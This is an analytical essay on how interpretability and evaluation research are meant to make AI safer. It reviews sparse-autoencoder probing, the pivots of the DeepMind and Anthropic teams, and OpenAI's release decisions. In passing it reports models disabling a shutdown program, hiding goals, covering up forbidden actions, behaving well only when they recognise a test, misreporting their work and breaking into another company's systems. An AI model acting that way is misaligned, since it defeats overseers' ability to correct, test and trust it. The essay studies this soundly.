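The list would also be extremely long. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher who replied to Segerie, estimated that an explanation might be up to 1,000 times shorter than the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would still be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. It would be hard to know when the list was complete. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that a tool could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still score only slightly worse on the usual measure of how well it reproduces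 the model's predictions.

Lucius Bushnaq, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was much more hopeful than Segerie, although he agreed in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a September 2023 debate, that interpretability was then "basically of no practical use for anything". He compared it to early quantum mechanics. He thought researchers were studying the wrong units. If you recorded the transistors in a laptop, asking which ones belonged to the web browser would not help. You would first need to translate their activity into program code, where the browser is a separate program.

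Bushnaq expected such a translation because neural networks work well on examples they have never seen. A network that had only stored its training data would fail on new examples, so networks that succeed must have learned something simpler than their billions of parameters suggest. Segerie replied that some knowledge may have no short description. Chess players memorise many endgames, and every neat definition of an ordinary object has exceptions. Bushnaq accepted that models store facts, but thought researchers could treat those as a database and concentrate on the rest. His argument gives a reason to think that a simpler description exists, but doesn't show that people can find it in time or would understand it.

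Dmitry Vaintrob gave up on complete lists but defended a more limited goal. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, he notes that engineers can check whether a bridge is stable without tracking the crystals in its steel. Similarly, deception might be visible at a high level, and only a few such behaviours might be active as the model writes each word, so checking for them would take little work. Vaintrob called this a "plausible myth" and did not think it more than 50% likely. One plausible exception is enough to answer the claim he was disputing, that interpretability almost never helps, but a funder choosing between two projects would need much more.

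### What Segerie took back

More than a year after his critique, Segerie reviewed it and rated his claims from over 90% likely to be right to under 10%. He wrote that he had been too confident in his criticism of enumerative safety, because sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected. He still didn't see how to turn a list of features into an argument that a model was safe. If a model misbehaves only in response to a secret trigger, and researchers build their list from ordinary conversations, they may never see the relevant feature.

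On deception, Segerie replaced "out of reach" with the claim that auditing was currently much simpler without interpretability. He was particularly surprised by a result from Anthropic, where researchers had trained models to misbehave on a hidden cue and found that simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity could catch them. He wanted to know whether the classifiers would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful, which is also the main uncertainty about the imaginary release team's detector.

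He also withdrew most of his warning that publishing interpretability research would speed up AI development, and admitted he had dismissed the value of scientific understanding too quickly. He had doubted that people could learn anything new by studying a model's internals, but Schut and colleagues had since found chess concepts inside DeepMind's AlphaZero that skilled players could learn and use.

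He kept his central claim. He could not name one technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat older methods at a practical job on a realistic task. He was also "very happy" with all of his own earlier recommendations, and had acted on them by moving away from interpretability and helping to found a French centre for AI safety.

### Are 19 reasons better than one?

Segerie's partial retreat leaves some of Nanda's pathways weaker and others about as strong as before. How much this matters for the whole list depends on whether one pathway can fail without the others failing too. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

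Suppose each of the 19 pathways has a 5% chance of working, and they are independent. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

Now suppose that they all need the same thing to be true, for example that researchers can find parts of an advanced model whose meaning they can trust. If that has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that any pathway works can't be higher than 20%, however many there are. To keep each pathway at 5% overall, its chance must be 25% when the shared assumption holds. The total is then:

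0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁹) ≈ 19.9%

| Pathways on the list | Independent | All dependent on one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 19 | 62% | 20% |

In the last column, pathways 11 to 19 together add about one percentage point. Someone who wanted to improve the odds would do better to test the shared assumption than to think of a twentieth pathway.

Nanda's actual list falls between the two columns. Auditing, regulation and trust between companies all need tools that work. Segerie similarly thought that the top-rated item, speeding up other alignment research, was valid only if other items on the list succeeded. But one item could work even if the tools are poor. Nanda suggested that searching for explanations might make it obvious how little anyone understands.

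How a researcher should respond when a pathway fails also depends on whether the pathways are independent. If they are, losing one lowers the total from 62% to 60%, and the researcher can reasonably carry on. But if the pathway failed because the shared assumption is false, the other 18 fail too. The researcher therefore has to ask why it failed before turning to the next one on the list.

So a long list of reasons may be sensible diversification, or it may supply a substitute whenever one reason fails. The difference shows only in how supporters respond when somebody refutes an item. Nanda's statement that interpretability can help in many ways does little to settle this, because it would still hold if almost any single item were refuted. His 2025 essay is better evidence, because in it he gave up hope of reliably detecting deception, the aim behind the item his group had ranked second,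 and described the weaker role he still expected interpretability to play.

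## How did interpretability teams change their reasons as results came in?

In May 2025, when Nanda gave up hope of reliably detecting deception, his team at Google DeepMind was already moving away from the tool it had spent much of 2024 on. Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change of priorities in December 2026. Both companies published what they hoped for and much of what they found, so readers can compare the dates of the reasons and the results.

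### What sparse autoencoders were for

Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, partly by looking at individual neurons, the small units that make up the network. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that some neurons made sense immediately, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to separate the jumble into features that people could understand. Anthropic announced early results in 2023, reporting that artificially activating a feature changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways, and that different models learned largely the same features, so lessons from one might carry over to another.

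The DeepMind team hoped SAEs would be a general-purpose tool that could turn any of a model's internal activity into something readable, which would make many other jobs in interpretability far easier. This theory of impact had many pathways, but all of them assumed that SAEs could do this, so it was important to test that assumption early.

Researchers could not easily check whether an SAE had found a model's true features, because nobody has a list of those features to compare against. They instead scored SAEs on having a small reconstruction error and few active features, which their training already rewarded. A new design counted as better if it made smaller errors with the same number of active features. By this measure, the field made steady progress.

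An SAE's reconstruction error can fall without the SAE becoming more useful. Suppose the difference between a lie and an honest answer accounts for 0.5% of the variation in a model's activity. If an old SAE reproduces 80% of the variation and a new one reproduces 90%, the error has halved, but both could still miss the entire 0.5%. Even an SAE that reproduced 99% could miss it, because the error score gives no extra weight to the variation that matters for catching lies.

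*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows the problem on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs the researchers tested reproduced about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real models may differ from the artificial data.

Researchers also scored how well a short description predicted when each feature would be active, and averaged the scores. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team pointed out that this average can mislead too. For example, an SAE with 100,000 features that has to rebuild a list of 3,500 numbers could use 3,500 features to copy the list exactly and make each of the other 96,500 stand for a particular pair of words. The average score would be high because almost all the features would be easy to describe, but the 3,500 that copied the list would be as obscure as the original numbers.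 The team now recommends giving more weight to features that are active more often.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team learned little about its main hope in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper. In that time, the team showed that SAEs could run on large models and found designs with smaller errors. But it didn't know how small the error had to be for SAEs to be useful for anything, so no error score could have given it a reason to stop.

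### Tests against simple methods

By early 2025 a few papers had reported practical successes with SAEs, including Marks's work on gender bias. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) noted that each paper studied a single example and that some used weaker baselines than others. They ran a broader test using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of SAE features.

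Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to have an advantage in difficult conditions because SAE features were supposed to correspond to real concepts, whereas an ordinary linear probe can use any pattern that happens to fit its examples. They also asked whether someone who already had the standard methods would do better by adding SAE probes. SAE probes outperformed the standard methods on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve results.

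In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says it was repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared when it found a stronger baseline. The researchers had badly wanted SAEs to win, which makes their negative result more convincing, since any bias they had probably favored SAEs. Their experience also suggests caution about earlier successes, if nobody looked as hard for a baseline that could match them.

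Smith and colleagues ran the DeepMind team's own test on recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, a task that matters to AI companies. They used Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character in a television show, and some of the harmless ones looked dangerous, for instance because they asked the model to count the words in a harmful request.

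The important test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data. The team predicted that SAE probes would do better on this test, for much the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples properly. With about 20 features, SAE probes handled familiar kinds of prompts well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

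Another experiment helps explain why. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt version of the activity and measured how much worse they did than probes trained on the original:

| SAE | Loss on familiar kinds of prompts | Loss on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on conversations | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Rebuilding the activity with the SAE hardly affected the probe's performance on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, performance fell by 0.048, so the probe ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with one in a thousand when it used the original activity. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed, and a test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have shown this.

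Smith and colleagues didn't think this result was enough reason to change direction. They also cited negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues, from a study of "unlearning" (making a model forget dangerous knowledge), and from Wu and colleagues, whose AxBench benchmark tested ways of steering a model's behaviour. Apollo Research had tried using SAE probes to detect deceptive behaviour, as the imaginary detector would, but linear probes did better. An Anthropic team found that SAEs gave a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse, but Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a more flexible ordinary probe could generally match the method that team had used.

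The DeepMind team therefore gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It kept SAEs as one of its tools and thought others should continue working on them, but it no longer expected SAEs to transform the field and suspected that researchers had invested too much in them.

Smith and colleagues list several explanations for the failure that would partly excuse SAEs. For example, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. They had also become unsure whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. The team could easily have written a new theory of impact around any of these doubts. Instead, they argued that if SAEs really were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a convincing task where SAEs win.

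### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. While preparing its data, the DeepMind team noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences from the data. This also helped the linear probes, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe.

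The best-known success came from a blind auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group trained a model with the hidden goal of pleasing the reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Four other groups received the model and a sample of its training data, and had to find out what was wrong with it. After letting them investigate freely, Anthropic showed them one of 52 behaviours the model had learned and asked them to explain its cause. Amodei reports that several groups succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

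This game is much closer to a real audit than measuring reconstruction error, because the investigators didn't know the answer and could fail. But the training data included some obviously suspicious documents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that some solutions therefore amounted to a fancy text search, and doubts that this would work on a model whose goal had arisen naturally. It still credits the game with real insights into finding hidden goals.

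After looking at several cases in which simpler methods did well, one researcher concluded that tasks where interpretability beats them are rarer than expected. SAEs can still save time because an investigator doesn't need to guess the problem before starting. The DeepMind team came to see them as a powerful tool for this kind of discovery. If researchers already know what they want to detect, the team recommends collecting labelled examples of it.

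The detector's builders know what they want to detect. If they had chosen SAEs because readable features should generalise better, these results would remove that reason. They could switch to a linear probe and keep the release team as their decision-maker. Or they could keep the SAE and look for dangers nobody has thought of, but then they would need a decision-maker willing to act on unexpected findings.

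### What the DeepMind team put in its place

The December 2025 essay explains a change the team had been making for about a year. The team had wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible, hoping this would eventually help advanced AI go well. Now it chooses particular safety problems and tries to solve them.

| | Earlier approach | Pragmatic approach |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal | Advanced AI goes well | The same |
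| Main aim in practice | A general, deep understanding of networks | Solving particular problems that stand in the way of the final goal |
| Evidence of progress in SAE work | Smaller reconstruction errors with few active features | Success on a proxy task, compared with simpler methods |
| Preferred method | Tools that take the model's internal activity apart | The simplest method that works, including just reading what the model writes |

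For a focused project, the team finds its proxy task by backchaining. It picks a problem that its theory of impact depends on, then a task that could show progress on that problem.

One of the team's projects began with reports that AI models sometimes resisted being shut down. A model was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be switched off before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the program that would switch it off, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. The underlying problem was how to tell whether alarming behaviour has a harmless explanation.

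The researchers first read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the maths or accept the shutdown. They predicted that a clearer instruction would resolve the confusion, and told the model that shutdown took absolute priority. It then complied every time. The project ended without anyone looking inside the model. Later work by Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

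This example shows that a proxy task can be a prediction rather than a score. That partly answers the worry that proxy tasks exclude research aimed at understanding, because a researcher who thinks they understand a behaviour can predict what will change it and then test the prediction.

Proxy tasks can also diverge from the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a hypothetical lie detector that works only when a model admits in its reasoning that it is about to lie. If 95% of the lies in a benchmark come with such an admission but only 5% of a future model's lies do, the detector would catch 95% of lies in the benchmark and 5% in use. More work on the benchmark could even make this worse if the builders improved only the detector's ability to recognize admissions.

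Reconstruction error was also a proxy, and researchers spent more than a year reducing it. A practical task can be a poor proxy too, but an outsider can more easily see what success on it would be worth. The team recommends regularly checking how success at a task could fail to advance its goal, and replacing the task when that happens. This requires researchers to be willing to abandon a task just as they are getting good at it.

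### A change of mind or a change of wording?

The main evidence against rationalization is that the team changed its work as well as its explanation. It tested a prediction about SAEs on a task it had chosen because it thought SAEs might do well there. When the prediction failed, researchers moved to other projects, so the team passes the counterfactual test for its SAE research. It did this even though it had put a great deal of effort into SAEs, which gave it the motive to defend past work described in Eyster and colleagues' model.

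The essay also says that interpretability researchers, including the team's own, have a strong bias towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques, and that this often leads them to make poor decisions. It opens with Anthropic's use of a simple steering method in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a footnote says that this case isn't the real reason for the team's views, which come from many projects. Unusually for a theory of impact, the essay separates what originally led the team to change direction from what it now considers the strongest argument, which is that the new approach seems to have more impact.

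A sceptic could reply that the team tested a tool but not its decision to work on interpretability, since its new plan still starts from the skills interpretability researchers have. The essay defends this as comparative advantage, meaning that people should work where they contribute most relative to others. Suppose a researcher gets three times as much done in interpretability as in AI policy. Moving to policy would make sense only if the same amount of progress there were worth more than three times as much. Researchers can legitimately count the skills they already have when making this choice.

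People have to estimate their own advantage, which is difficult because they usually know much more about their current field than about the alternatives. A researcher who has never tried policy work can easily believe their advantage is tenfold. The argument can also be reused indefinitely, because if one interpretability project fails, the researcher's skills will still suit another project in the same area.

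The team has made this objection harder to assess by broadening the definition of its subject. It used to study models' internals in order to understand them. Its subject now includes any work that either uses a model's internals or aims to understand the model. The essay acknowledges that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. The broader definition lets researchers drop a favourite tool when something simpler works, as they did in the shutdown project, but it also means that almost any useful result can count in favour of the team's approach.

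These points suggest that the reasons guide which projects the team does, while its members' skills and interests set the range of projects it considers. That is an ordinary way for a specialist team to work, and the essay says so openly. It also tells researchers to consider something else if a project doesn't suit the field's strengths. The evidence would be stronger if the team had found that a problem needed none of its skills and handed it to other people, or if members had left for an area they judged more important.

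One long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for writing the essay, because most people change direction quietly, but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. If most people do change quietly, the public record undercounts these changes. When a team's published reasons have never changed, a reader can't tell whether the team ignored its results or changed direction without writing about it.

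### Anthropic's target for 2027

Amodei was much more optimistic in April 2025. He compared the aim of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan the model, fix the problems they found and scan it again. He said he would "bet strongly" that the field would reach this point within 5–10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

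He acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value, and presented the auditing game as an early attempt to close it. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the company had found at most about 3% of the concepts in its model.

The 2027 goal has a date and could fail, unlike a promise to "advance understanding". It would still be difficult to check whether a tool had found most of a real model's problems, because nobody knows how many there are. Anthropic could plant 50 different flaws in test models and count how many its auditors find, but finding 40 would show only that the tools detect most planted flaws, and natural ones might be harder to find.

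Amodei also gave a commercial reason for the work. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that need to explain their decisions, and he invited competitors who disliked this to invest in it too. A company can sincerely hold both reasons, but the commercial one might keep the research going even if the safety case weakened. Continued investment alone would therefore be weak evidence of which reason was guiding the research.

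### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups challenged one of the original arguments for SAEs, that individual neurons are too jumbled to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January) reported that neurons describe a model's processing as sparsely as SAE features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the early evidence. He wrote that the neurons in one much-studied image model had looked incoherent mainly because of the model's design and the weak tools of the time. After ordinary improvements to the design, people could easily interpret at least 99% of the neurons in the model's last layer.

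Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire then studied a recent language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they examined and increase the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons could be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text. Like the early SAE results, these findings address whether people can describe a model's parts, but they don't establish that the descriptions help anyone make a model safer.

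On 23 November, Anthropic published two posts about neurons. They appeared on its Alignment Science Blog, and one of the two researchers did the work in a fellowship programme, so they were not an announcement that the interpretability team had changed course. In the first post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, not only at what makes them respond. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

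The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison with baselines came out on the same day as the argument that neurons are readable, whereas the DeepMind team had needed more than a year to reach that stage with SAEs.

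If these findings hold up, they remove one reason for using SAEs without weakening the case for interpretability. They may strengthen it, since researchers wouldn't have to train a second network before studying the first. This is a replacement pathway, but its supporters reached it through new experiments on the original problem.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the Anthropic team used to focus on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research.

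The DeepMind team had emphasised the limits of its favourite tool, whereas Lindsey begins with what other people at the company now need. Claude models had broken into real systems during tests and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" when they acted. The research therefore serves investigators with a specific question to answer, which the plan to understand everything did not.

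Lindsey also argues that reading what models write is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Segerie had recommended watching models' words instead of their internal activity. If the words reveal less, his preferred baseline is weaker, which strengthens the case for studying internal activity.

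An interpretability team has an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but two competing companies reported the same trend, and the argument would have been a poor one in 2023. The argument is also incomplete, because even if written reasoning reveals less, tools that read internal activity may not reveal enough to replace it. To find out, someone would have to compare the two on cases where a model misbehaves without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

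Both teams changed what they expected interpretability to achieve and how soon. They put less weight on complete understanding and more on helping with present problems. Both still believed that people trained in interpretability can make advanced AI safer, and the evidence against SAEs was never strong enough to require them to abandon that belief. Lindsey's timescale allows a more direct check on the new reasons. By June 2028, the research that Anthropic's team was prioritising in December 2026 should have changed how the company monitors, investigates or trains its models.

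## Do AI evaluations reach anyone who would act on them?

Evaluations seem to have a simpler theory of impact than interpretability, since most are meant to inform a particular decision, such as whether to release a model. But they help only if someone with the authority to act would respond to a bad result.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) was an early attempt to set out the whole chain from evaluation to impact. Apollo tests AI systems for deception and dangerous abilities, and it hoped its tests could expose a dangerous model before its public release. They could also give developers more than one try at alignment, because a failure during a test does much less harm than one after release. And a striking result, such as evidence that a model can hack better than any person, might persuade politicians to regulate.

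These and other published statements contain four main pathways:

| Pathway | Who would act | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Release threshold | The company's leaders | Delay, restrict or cancel a model |
| Regulation | A government agency | Demand safeguards or block a release |
| Persuasion | Politicians and the public | Pass or support new rules |
| Science of measurement | Other evaluators | Build tests that predict behaviour better |

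In 2023, auditors could only make recommendations, which companies were free to ignore. Apollo Research wrote that audits had little point if nobody acted on them, so it assumed that regulators would eventually require a response to worrying results. It also warned that companies might use audits to look safer than they were, and that auditors with only a few large customers would be tempted to please them. Because Apollo wrote down its assumptions, anyone can check them.

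Similar concerns appear in more recent statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose authors include people from Apollo and from METR, another organisation that tests advanced models, proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. It recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also calls for quality standards to keep auditing from becoming a "checkbox exercise". The speaker in a talk called *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* warned that people who are unclear about what an audit is may pass laws that only look effective.

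### What score would have been too high?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability, OpenAI won't release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI can therefore release a model that has crossed a threshold once it judges that the added protections are good enough.

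A threshold also needs a rule that connects it to test results, and in 2025 the companies rarely published one. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote about their models' dangerous abilities. OpenAI ran four biology tests on o3, which did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but didn't say what test result would show that they could. DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what those thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

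A company could have a clear rule and keep it private. Its evaluations would then reach a decision-maker, though nobody outside the company could confirm this. The reports lacked the equivalent of a stop condition, which Stein-Perlman thought should be easy to add.

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. A model that has a 10% chance of solving a task will probably fail if it gets one attempt, but with ten independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is:

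1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then at about 0.72 after allowing it several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad cases, so they don't show how large the error usually is. Still, a threshold offers little protection if testers can move a model's score above or below it by changing the number of attempts.

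Readers often can't judge an evaluation for themselves. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

By 2026 there was a better record. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

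OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that Astra had reached it. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

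OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying customers within days. This was a rare case in which outsiders could see the threshold, the result and the decision.

They could not see how much of the delay was due to the evaluation. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks because agents in one of its earlier cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The threshold wasn't fixed either. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework itself. The revision may have made the framework stricter, but a company that can change its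 own threshold as a model approaches it is less constrained than one that has to ask a regulator.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. It made the decision at the end of September, having planned to launch the model in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

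Cancelling a more capable model weeks before its launch is expensive, so the tests probably mattered. The contrast with GPT-6 Astra supports this. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and released it. Within a month, it got a worse result on the same broad question for the more capable model and cancelled it. Either case alone would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI might have released Astra whatever the tests showed, and might have had an unrelated reason to cancel the other model.

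The comparison isn't perfect. Zeff notes that the cancellation followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, which may have made OpenAI more cautious than the scores alone would have. It's also unclear what rule OpenAI applied. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, but "the bar" could mean a fixed score or a requirement that a model be no worse than its predecessor. Under the second rule, a company that releases one badly behaved model can go on releasing models that are just as bad.

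In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The gap was fairly short, since the later model GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month. Whether the cancellation made users safer depends on whether OpenAI had fixed the dishonesty by then or the new model had only learned to pass the tests.

### When the model recognises the test

That second possibility is realistic. In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, and it behaved well when it noticed. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

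Suppose Anthropic had promised to hold back any model that misbehaved in more than 5% of tests. Sonnet 4.5 would have passed before the adjustment and failed after it, at 8%. Neither figure is necessarily the true rate. The 8% may be too low because the adjustment was only partial, but changing the model's internal activity could also have affected its behaviour in other ways. A company could have a named decision-maker and an exact threshold and still approve a model it meant to hold back, because the test no longer measured the behaviour the threshold was meant to limit.

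Apollo warned of a version of this in 2023, when it said that models that pass every test may include those best at deceiving testers.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra raise the same question. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and added tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its job. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked them in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI clearly built this test to inform a decision, since it needed to know whether the new model would repeat the incident. But Astra might have left the targets alone because it respects limits or because it recognized the test, and only the first explanation would be reassuring about how it would behave in real use.

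### Regulators with and without a public rule

Apollo looked to regulation to address the weakness of voluntary commitments. The UK government's early document *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each one, and be ready to pause if those protections aren't in place. It offered these as ideas for companies' own policies, so the companies would still decide what to do.

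Some requirements have since become law. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. A regulator who receives such a document knows more about how a company tests its models, but would also have to act on a bad result to complete the pathway.

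The US government intervened more directly in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the order has created one in practice.

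There is a decision-maker with real power and a decision on record, but no public rule for how test results lead to decisions. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not explain how the framework operates, so outsiders can't tell what result would lead the government to restrict a model, or whether test results decide the matter at all.

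There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Apollo itself recommended withholding some tests from developers, who might otherwise train their models to pass them, and detailed results could help attackers. But the government could keep the questions private and still publish the kinds of ability it tests for, who reviews the results, and what those reviewers can do. Without that information, an independent evaluator who writes "this will inform the US government" is guessing, and may never find out whether the guess was right.

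### The persuasive memo

Persuasion is the easiest pathway to claim because it doesn't need a rule. In a discussion of the DeepMind interpretability team's change of direction, Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, complained that most of AI safety was trying to write "a really persuasive memo to send to politicians". He had first written "almost the entire field", but softened it after criticism.

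He complained that many researchers no longer try to make models more aligned, and instead do work that pays off mainly through politics. He also had doubts about practical engineering that makes models safer without explaining anything fundamental about intelligence. He said he couldn't tell whether evaluations, among other things, were good, bad or neutral overall. He gave the example of research on models that behave differently in tests, which could help people fix those models but could also turn into producing evidence to convince politicians and company leaders.

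Shah, of Google DeepMind, replied that many people think they can substantially reduce the risk without a deep theory of intelligence, and that most progress in the world comes from this kind of work. He thought that either monitoring what models write as they reason or methods for controlling a model that might be misaligned could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of it beforehand. He accepted that any part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but expected the field as a whole to do considerably more good than harm. Another participant didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but still thought major reductions in risk were possible.

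Shah defends modest aims well. A project that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9% is very valuable, and its author needn't pretend it solves alignment. But Shah's examples all change how people train or supervise models, so he answers Ngo's doubts about engineering better than Ngo's complaint about memos. One forecaster whose work Ngo had criticised objected separately that forecasting and proposing ambitious plans to the world aren't modest at all.

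A memo to a politician can have a good theory of impact, since a government may be the only body able to stop a careless company from releasing the kind of model a careful one has held back. But alarming results are more persuasive, which gives researchers a reason to report only those. Suppose a team tests ten models for the ability to manipulate people, finds it in one, and sends politicians only that result. If it had found nothing, it would have sent nothing and tested ten more. No finding could then count against the project, and the politicians would get a misleading picture of the risk.

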